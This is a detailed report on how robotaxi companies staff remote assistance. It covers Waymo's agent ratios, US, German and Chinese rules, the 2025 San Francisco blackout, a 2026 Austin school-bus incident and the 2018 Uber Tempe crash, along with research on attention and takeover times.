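The count of 70 agents dates from February 2026, and Waymo's fleet has grown since. In October, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put it at 4,000 to 4,500 in 15 US metropolitan areas. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would now cover about 57 to 64 cars.

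Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to a report by the news site Semafor that Stumpf cites. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 465 agents on duty. Filling each seat around the clock takes 4.8 employees, so Waymo would need about 2,200 people. Waymo expects to need fewer because software improvements have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, a trend it expects to continue. It gives no numbers, and expansion would at first increase requests per mile if cars in new cities meet more situations that their software handles badly.

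Trips are also becoming a poorer measure of remote agents' work. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. That is about 357,000 a week, nearly as many as Waymo provided in the whole country in February. But its cars now drive almost half their miles without a passenger. An empty car needs an agent at a closed lane just as a full one does, so requests per mile are a better basis for staffing than requests per trip.

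### Ratios and working hours elsewhere

Two Chinese companies, WeRide and Pony.ai, have told investors how many cars they have per remote operator. Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics magazine, reports that WeRide had 40 in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and that Pony.ai had 20. The magazine got the figures from a newsletter that follows the companies' earnings calls. The two ratios may not be comparable, since one company could be counting operators on duty and the other all operators employed.

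WeRide's worldwide average is also a poor guide to staffing in any one city, because the ratio varies widely between places. In Saudi Arabia, the company had one operator for every three cars. A company entering a new market may use more operators per car because its software has not yet been used on local roads, because the authorities require it, or because a small fleet cannot share operators efficiently.

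Tesla has not published a ratio of remote assistants to cars. Futurism relays reporting from January 2026 that Tesla removed safety monitors from some of its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, but appeared to have people follow them in a second car for the whole trip. If so, each of those robotaxis had at least one human supervisor on the road who would be missed in a count of remote operators.

Working hours vary almost as much as the ratios. Aurora's 12-hour shifts are the longest disclosed, and its specialists must leave their workstations during breaks. Tesla's operators spend 7.5 hours in the seat, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch, for at most five days in a row. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, but it runs its desks only from 7:45 a.m. to 6 p.m. Waymo's example shifts last nine hours and overlap by an hour at each change, so covering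 one seat for 24 hours takes 27 paid hours.

None of the companies presented evidence for its choice of hours. A Waymo agent can log out when tired, and the software then sends that agent's requests to someone else. This is possible because cars aren't assigned to particular agents, but it is harder to arrange when only a few people are on duty.

Companies can also adjust the number of cars instead of staffing. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they are too busy, it can bring in more staff, move sessions to another center or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers. For a company with a small fleet, taking cars out of service may be the cheapest way to keep waits short, though cars already on the road still need help until they park.

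### Why nobody publishes how often people help

Markey also asked in what share of sessions a person's input changes the car's plan. All seven companies withheld this figure, as they did the intervention rate. Waymo said the data was a trade secret that would show competitors its engineering progress and growth plans, and that releasing such operational details would be a national security risk. Nuro also cited security. May Mobility objected that its rate changes quickly and that companies define sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead.

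Waymo's most substantial argument is that the raw number of help requests is "not material" to judging the driving, because its cars request help early, as a precaution, and usually solve the problem before anyone replies. A lower rate might mean only that the cars had become less likely to request help in the same situations.

Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who co-wrote the drone study on waiting times, told Wired, according to Futurism, that companies keep their remote operations hidden "because then it would make it clear how not-capable these systems really are." Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. It finds Tesla's silence especially worrying because the company's operators can drive the cars remotely.

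Waymo objects that requests the car resolves by itself distort the intervention rate. This objection does not apply to the share of sessions in which a person changed the car's plan, because that share would leave those requests out. Regulators could also define a session the same way for every company, which would meet May Mobility's objection.

Motional's letter shows that a company can release useful information without disclosing its rate of remote interactions. In 2022 about 90% of these interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but that share fell to about 6% after Motional improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. Motional didn't disclose the total number of interactions, so the shares don't show whether it fell. But the shift shows that the work of remote staff can change almost completely within four years, and training and screens designed for one kind of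 problem may soon be out of date.

### What American law requires

The United States has no federal standard for remote robotaxi staff. California, where Waymo does much of its business, has the most developed rules. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of regulations that took effect in April 2026, legally distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. Anyone who remotely performs even part of the driving in real time counts as a remote driver, which would include a Tesla operator steering a car at 8 mph.

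A company that wants to test or operate driverless cars must describe its remote operations to the state in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicles are safe enough. The safety case must cover what triggers a request for help, how fast remote staff respond, what they see, how they train, and the average and maximum network delays. The company must also explain how it tested that the system copes with those delays. The state's definition of a safety case sets no limits on response times or delays, so each company proposes and defends its own standard.

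Since July 2026 California has also required companies to answer calls from emergency services on a dedicated phone line within 30 seconds. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) adds that a company has two minutes after an official's message to direct its cars to leave or avoid an emergency area. No similar time limit applies to a company's response when a car requests help.

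A fixed ratio of staff to cars came close to becoming law. When State Senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, came before the state Senate's transportation committee in April 2026, it required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis at all times. By June it required one for every five. For a fleet of 3,000, the first version would have required 1,000 people on duty and the second 600, compared with Waymo's 70.

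The main evidence for such numbers was an experiment by Bogg and Birrell, summarized in the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). People who monitored simulated automated vehicles did best with five to seven at a time and could cope with up to nine for a while. With only three, they began to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for faults and intervening needlessly, which counts against the bill's original ratio. The Senate committee noted that other studies had arrived at figures from two to twelve vehicles per person.

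But Bogg and Birrell studied continuous monitoring, whereas Waymo's agents answer requests and do not monitor the cars. A person watching five cars must divide attention among them, while an agent in a pool gives each request full attention and ignores the other cars. The experiment therefore supports limiting how many cars one person watches, but it has little bearing on how many cars can share a pool of agents.

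Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the ratio had no connection to requests per hour, trip or mile. That objection is fair for an ordinary day, but the union that sponsored the bill was thinking of the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped all over the city and callers from the emergency services waited on hold. A one-to-five ratio would have meant paying hundreds of people who normally have little to do. This is wasteful, but reserve capacity requires staff who are idle most of the time.

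Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026, without a staffing ratio. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) summarizes the final text as requiring companies to maintain enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may run at once. This requirement would not by itself increase the number of remote assistants. Companies must also send technicians to the scene immediately after a crash or an official's request. Most of the law applies from July 2028.

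Two other changes favored the industry. Earlier versions would have required every remote assistant to work in the United States and hold a California license, which would have ended Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines for its California cars. The final law applies these requirements only to remote drivers and accepts any license valid for driving in California. The June version would also have required the state to publish monthly counts of incidents in which remote staff took control. The final reporting rules cover technicians' response times, stopped vehicles, crashes and emergencies, so the rate at which people help the cars can stay secret.

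Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, and in March 2026 his office promised a bill on where remote staff work, their qualifications, network delays and reporting. He does not appear to have introduced it by early December. His AV Safety Data Act, introduced in January, would require companies to report miles, unplanned stoppages and injuries, but not interventions.

Congress has made more progress on trucks. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* describes a House bill that would require remote staff who perform the driving task to have a commercial license and be in the United States. The bill, which would not cover robotaxis, was approved by a committee 62 to 2 in May, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026).

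### Rules in Germany, Britain and China

Germany was early to give remote assistants a legal role. Its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve maneuvers it proposes. A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification, whereas American companies mostly ask for a driver's license and a clean record. The German law does not set a maximum number of vehicles per supervisor.

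Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a licensed operating company must detect and respond to problems on trips with nobody in charge on board, and ministers set the details in later regulations. The global rules that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 mainly concern vehicle approval, so countries still largely decide how many remote staff are required and what qualifications they need.

In trial guidelines of December 2023, China's transport ministry allowed fully driverless taxis to operate with remote safety staff if the city government agreed and the company had at least one such staff member for every three cars. WeRide's 40 cars per operator and Pony.ai's 20 are far above that ratio. Either the companies count their operators differently from the ministry, or cities have allowed them to exceed the guideline.

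## Two failures of remote assistance: the San Francisco blackout and the Austin school bus

Waymo's roughly 70 agents are enough on an ordinary day. On December 20, 2025, they fell behind when a power failure in San Francisco caused many cars to request help at about the same time. Three weeks later, in Austin, an agent responded to a car's request for help but gave the wrong answer. More staff would have helped in San Francisco but probably not in Austin.

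### Five quiet hours, then a backlog

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals across the area went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes the software also requests confirmation from a remote agent, and the car stays where it is until someone answers. Waymo introduced this precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

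Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first signals failed around noon, and for hours the cars crossed them without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. the company began returning cars to the depot because some of its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the software could usually handle one, and the backlog came from the crossings where it requested confirmation.

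Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, described an earlier start to the problems with the cars. She told a hearing in March 2026 that the problems began almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Her department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the same hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed the hotline. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout.

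### What the figure of 1,500 robotaxis counts

SFCTA reported that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled that day, but only 829 drove in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 p.m. The figure almost certainly comes from the 1,593 "stoppage events" in Waymo's filing, about two per car. The state defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

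Waymo says the 1,593 stops may include cars that were held up by ordinary congestion or another stationary vehicle rather than by dark signals, and that only a manual review could establish whether a car needed help. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in the rest, which agrees with SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals, or 4% of 1,593. Police officers or firefighters moved at least two of those cars.

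The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm because a two-minute stop counts the same as one that delays an ambulance for forty minutes. Waymo declined to say at the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

### How one cause overwhelms an adequate staff

A rough calculation shows how the backlog could arise. Suppose 400 cars are driving in the dark area at once and each reaches a dark signal every five minutes of driving, which makes 80 arrivals a minute. Suppose also that ordinary requests from all cities keep half of the 70 agents busy and that each confirmation takes one minute. The other 35 agents can then answer 35 confirmations a minute. Only the figure of 70 agents comes from Waymo, and it dates from two months after the blackout.

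| Dark signals at which a car requests confirmation | Agents needed for confirmations | Average wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | Almost none | 4 |
| 25% | 19 | Almost none | 19 |
| 75% | 52 | 3.8 minutes | 167 |
| 100% | 67 | 5.4 minutes | 225 |

In the last row, 400 cars share 35 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 400 / 35 = 11.4 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes, is helped for one, and waits for the other 5.4. The queue stops growing at that point only because a waiting car does not reach another signal.

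Staffing that looks generous when each car has a 25% chance of requesting help fails badly when the chance is 75%, although that is only three times as high. The company would not have foreseen this with Erlang C, which assumes that requests are independent. If agents answered requests in order of arrival, the delay would also spread to other cities, and a car facing a row of cones in Phoenix would wait as long as one at a dark signal in San Francisco.

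In the worst row, the company would need 102 agents, with 67 for the confirmations and 35 for everything else. Taking half the cars off the road would give the same relief, because 200 cars would need only 33 agents for confirmations. A company of Waymo's size can afford a reserve of 32 people for a blackout in one city. A disaster that affected all 2,500 cars it then had would need more than 400 agents for the confirmations alone, so at that scale the cars must be able to get out of the way without waiting for an agent's answer.

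### Who or what failed in San Francisco

Koopman, the automated-vehicle safety researcher, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought it should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. The timeline mostly supports him. Waymo knew about the outage by 3 p.m. and kept the service open for 55 minutes after requests surged. Its representatives told the hearing that PG&E's repair estimates had been too optimistic and that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, which is a good reason to finish trips already under way but a weak one for accepting new trips.

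The software was partly at fault, because Waymo had designed it to wait for an answer even at an intersection. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, does not count such a pause in an active lane as a minimal risk condition. He also speculates that poor sorting of requests may have made the delays worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and a car stuck behind another cannot act on an answer until the one in front moves.

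Retrieving the cars was another bottleneck. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, drawing on Washington Post reporting, describes a flurry of requests to tow-truck companies during the blackout. Waymo does not give tow crews a car's exact location, and one operator said that finding it can take ten minutes to an hour. Police sometimes move the cars instead. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, an officer got into the car and drove it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). A count of 70 remote agents does not include the work done by tow crews and police.

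Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in dark-signal requests. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there cross intersections with fewer requests. At the hearing, it described better training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that the company also claimed to have strengthened its ability to add staff in a crisis, but gave no numbers. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings wants the federal government to require such backup.

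Marking the blackout region is probably the most effective of these changes. In the table, reducing the share of signals that trigger a request from 100% to 25% removes the wait without hiring anyone. But it also removes a human check when intersections are unusually confusing. Police had to direct traffic by hand during the blackout, and Waymo's cars have since had trouble with manual traffic control. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a software recall in November 2026 after a collision. The car had obeyed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo says it had completed the update by November 6.

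### A fleet-wide stop in Wuhan

A fleet can also stop because of a fault in the company's own systems. On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and later attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police reported no injuries, though Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

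Some of the cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers cannot easily leave on foot, and Gioino (2026) reports that people were stuck for up to two hours. One passenger needed half an hour to reach a customer representative, according to ForkLog's *Apollo Go robotaxi malfunction leads to road accidents* (2026). If the fault also cut the cars off from remote staff, extra remote assistants could not have moved them. The operator would instead have needed people in reserve to answer passengers' calls and crews to drive the cars away.

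The Chinese government responded by suspending new licenses for driverless vehicles, including those of Baidu's competitors, as Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports. It also required local governments to strengthen their safety reviews.

### The wrong answer in Austin

Waymo's cars already had a history of passing stopped school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in September 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The new software classified some cars that had stopped for a bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17, but the violations continued. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses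 were running, and Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, published a preliminary account of the January 12, 2026, incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane of an undivided street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

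The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time heading east. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

The software had correctly stopped the car, and the remote agent's answer let it proceed. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned whether the agent held an American driver's license and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licenses applies to its overseas staff. A delay of a fraction of a second would matter little because the bus was standing still.

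The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. When it opened the investigation, CBS News said it would likely take 12 to 14 months, while Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected 12 to 24. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the school bus violations had occurred after Waymo's software fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March. If the software alone caused most of these violations, more accurate agents would not have prevented them.

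### What a car can reject

All seven companies that replied to Markey assured him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk." The Austin case shows how little this promise covers. The lane beyond the bus may well have been clear on January 12, in which case nothing the sensors measured would have conflicted with driving on. The danger was that a child might step out from behind the bus, which is why the law requires drivers to wait even when they see nobody.

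To reject the answer, the software would have needed its own estimate of whether the signals were active, and it would have had to keep using that estimate after the agent replied. Probability theory gives a rule for combining the two:

odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of a "No" if the signals are active / chance of a "No" if they are not)

Suppose the software estimates an 80% probability that the bus's signals are active (odds of 4 to 1), and that agents answer this question wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active fall to 4 × 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.08, which leaves a probability of about 7.5% that driving on would mean illegally passing a bus that is loading children. The car would stay stopped if its software combined the agent's answer with its own estimate in this way, but it drives on if the software treats the answer as final.

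The NTSB's account does not include the software's estimate, so Waymo's system may have combined that estimate with the remote agent's answer and still calculated an acceptable risk. If so, either the estimate was far too low for a bus with flashing lights in daylight, or the system gave the agent's answer too much weight.

### Why an agent might answer "No"

The question combined two others, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An agent who recognized the bus but missed the lights would therefore give the same "No" as one who mistook it for a city bus. With separate questions, the software could have identified which condition the agent had rejected. A narrow question also directs attention to one object. An agent who was first asked to describe the scene might have noticed the children.

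*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a more careful procedure, based on interviews with experts. The remote operator assesses the situation, confirms the vehicle's path, and then watches the vehicle carry it out, ready to intervene. An agent who kept watching in Austin might have seen the stop arms as the car approached. The procedure takes longer than a one-word answer, and it helps only if the agent can still stop the car.

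The view may also have been poor. The bus was across the street, with at least one lane between it and the Waymo, and three cars drove between them. Any of the cars could have briefly hidden the lights or a stop arm. Traffic moving past a bus also suggests that drivers on the scene see no reason to stop, which was misleading in this case.

Pressure to answer quickly would make all these mistakes more likely. The NTSB's account does not show that the agent was hurried, but companies have a reason to hurry their agents because faster answers let them employ fewer people. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, lists the pressure to run cheap call centers among the incentives to do the wrong thing. He argues that a remote assistant and their employer should be accountable wherever a human driver would be, to the extent that they avoidably contributed to the harm.

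A quick response from remote assistance had almost no value in Austin, because the car was empty, the law required it to wait, and the bus would soon have left. A company could therefore set response-time targets by type of request, with a short one for a car that blocks an intersection and none for a car that has stopped for a possible school bus.

Even careful agents will make mistakes. If a fleet sends 588 requests an hour and agents answer one in 1,000 wrongly, they give about 14 wrong answers a day. Most will be harmless because the software can detect the problem or because little depends on the answer, but the rest are worth checking twice.

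### What a second opinion would cost

Daw and colleagues cite research in which combining several people's answers to the same task improved accuracy. In the example above, a second agent's independent "No" would lower the probability of active signals from 7.5% to about 0.2%. But if a quarter of wrong answers come from something that would mislead both agents, such as a car blocking the camera's view, the probability falls only to about 2%. The second agent should therefore see a different camera angle or a later moment, and should not see the first agent's answer.

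Checking every request twice would double the work. The company would need 140 agents on duty at a time instead of 70, and at 4.8 employees per seat it would have to hire about 336 more people.

Checking only school bus questions takes far fewer staff. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. If there are 5,000 such encounters, all within the 20 hours a week when buses are running, and each needs a second opinion that takes 30 seconds, the extra work is about 42 hours a week. That would keep about two people busy while buses are running, so three extra agents would each stay below the 70% limit. The actual workload is probably smaller, because most encounters should not need even a first opinion.

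A stricter software rule might cost less still. A car that detects a possible school bus could wait until the bus leaves, and request help only if the bus has not moved for several minutes. Koopman also suggests using online bus-tracking software to avoid the buses.

A second agent's review would have to be optional in an emergency. In the blackout example, where vehicles request confirmation at a quarter of dark traffic signals, having two agents check each request would raise the number of agents needed from 19 to 38, and only 35 were free.

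## Taking over in seconds: the 2018 Tempe crash and the experiments on attention

The Waymo cars in San Francisco and Austin stood still while they waited for a person to answer, but a person who supervises a moving robot may have only seconds to see a problem and act. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the employee.

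### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph in the right lane. The woman was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown object that will stay where it is | Looking down |
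| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, then expects it to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognizes an emergency, holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
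| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

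Uber had added the one-second hold because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not sound an alert to tell the operator that the hold had begun. After the hold, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and would otherwise slow down gently. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the pedestrian when the hold began. Once fully applied, the brakes could stop the car from 43 mph in about 68 feet on that road, so immediate braking would have avoided the crash or reduced the impact to a few miles an hour.

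Uber relied on the operator to cover that second. Even an alarm at the start of that second would have come too late for most people, so she could help only if she had already noticed the pedestrian. The NTSB calculates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that braking on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The system started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, but slowing down usually gave her time to walk clear.

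### From two people per car to one

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that the change added to the driver's work, because using the tablet meant looking away from the road, and removed a second person who might have seen the hazard. The operator in the Tempe crash was streaming television on her phone, which would have been much harder with a colleague in the next seat. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds.

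The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing one. Supervisors could watch recordings from the camera facing the operator but rarely did unless someone reported a problem. In the 11 months to February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. That should have warned Uber that the rule alone did not work. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and she had received an award for her performance.

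They also concluded that Uber had underestimated automation complacency, which means checking a system too little because it seldom fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. But she could still respond to an alarm. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took over three seconds after the software signaled that it was returning control.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people per car and a top speed of 25 mph. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and alerted a supervisor. Uber also removed the one-second hold. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which would have protected the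 pedestrian even with the same distracted operator.

### Why attention fades

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying lapses of attention during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing submarines. In his best-known experiment, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about one in six double steps in the first half hour of a two-hour session and about one in four after that. Performance did not decline this way when Mackworth alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests.

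Later experimenters have found the decline in many other tasks, so the basic result is well established, but they disagree about its cause. People may become worse at distinguishing the signal, or they may report it less readily because it is rare.

The NTSB cites evidence of a related problem, complacency, from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It tends to be weaker in simple tasks and stronger when the automation rarely fails. Complacency therefore cancels some of the benefit of a better policy. Suppose a robot makes 100 dangerous mistakes a year and its watcher catches 90% of them, leaving 10. If a new policy makes only 10 such mistakes but the watcher, now less attentive, catches half of them, 5 remain, so a tenfold drop in the robot's mistakes only halves the number that go uncaught.

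Mackworth's participants were trying to see the signal and still missed it, whereas the Tempe operator had stopped looking. A camera that tracks gaze can detect when someone looks away, but it can't reliably detect when someone faces the road without taking it in. Shorter watches address this lapse in attention but require more staff. A company that alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests would need two people for every seat, unless the resting person could do other useful work.

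### How long a takeover takes

To take over, a person must notice a signal, understand the situation, decide what to do, and move a hand or foot to do it. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all in driving simulators. They measured from the alert or hazard to the driver's first action. The average was 2.72 seconds, or 2.25 seconds in urgent situations. Comparisons within studies show what changes it:

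| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Having eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower (few studies) |
| An alert by sound or vibration instead of a purely visual one | 1.41 s faster (few studies) |
| An alert of any kind instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| A second takeover in the same experiment | 1.00 s faster |

The last row suggests that surprise adds about a second. People could take even longer to respond to a real failure after months of uneventful work, because participants in an experiment expect something to happen. But people whose job is to watch the road may be faster. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in the vehicles of four manufacturers.

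A warning time based on the average response would leave slower drivers without enough time to take over. Claims Journal (2017) reports an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found the same pattern of many quick responses and a long tail of slow ones.

A driver can also grab the wheel before understanding the situation. Lu, Happee and de Winter estimate that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness, an understanding of what is around them and what will happen next. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands* gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with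 3 seconds' warning, reacted most safely with 7, and understood the situation best with 16 to 30. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* cites estimates of 20 seconds or more for ships, even for a person who is already in the control room.

These results explain why researchers recommend warning times, usually 5 to 15 seconds, that are several times the average takeover time. Liang and colleagues calculate that the recommended times leave drivers an average of six seconds after they take over. More warning does not always help, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

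### Remote operators and delay

A remote operator who receives a call from an unfamiliar robot has even more to work out than a driver in the car, who at least knows what road it is on and where it was heading. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* warns of a potentially hazardous delay while the operator finds out why the vehicle needs help. The operator also has a poorer view, because information can be lost or distorted when cameras capture the scene, a network transmits it and a screen displays it. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) cites research in which people who relied on video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects.

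The experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* described a procedure that largely avoids the need to take over in seconds. The remote driver takes over only after the vehicle has reached a safe state. After passing the obstacle, the driver brings the vehicle back to a safe state before returning control to the software. This works if the vehicle can reach a safe state by itself, which the Uber car could not do in time.

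Network delay adds only a fraction of a second to a takeover lasting several seconds, but in continuous steering it affects every correction. An operator who sees the car drifting left steers right, sees no change yet, steers further and overshoots. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey bases its warning about 300 milliseconds of delay on a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues, but a single threshold is unlikely to suit every speed and task.

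Robot arms allow a different solution. In experiments at MIT in the 1960s, William Ferrell found that people who controlled a manipulator with a delay of a second or more moved it a little, stopped, waited to see the result and moved again. An operator can slowly pick up a bottle this way, but can't catch one that is already rolling off the table.

### Experienced operators wait longer

The right moment to intervene also depends on what the robot can solve by itself. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. In each of four maps, the robot eventually got stuck or chose a poor route. Participants could intervene once per map by giving it a new point to drive to, and the researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

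The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the others, often at the first sign of stalling. Experienced operators gave the robot time to free itself, and their help let it explore more ground. When novices intervened, the area the robot covered did not differ significantly from what it covered alone. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 on a ten-point scale, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while people with intermediate experience rated theirs at 4.2. On one map, the robot did better without any human help.

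The expert group had only five people, and the analysis treated each person's four attempts as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The result also comes from a task in which waiting does little harm. An operator who learns from a stuck tunnel robot that waiting helps might wait too long when an arm is swinging toward someone's hand. Training therefore needs to teach which failures the robot can recover from and which ones require the operator to step in immediately.

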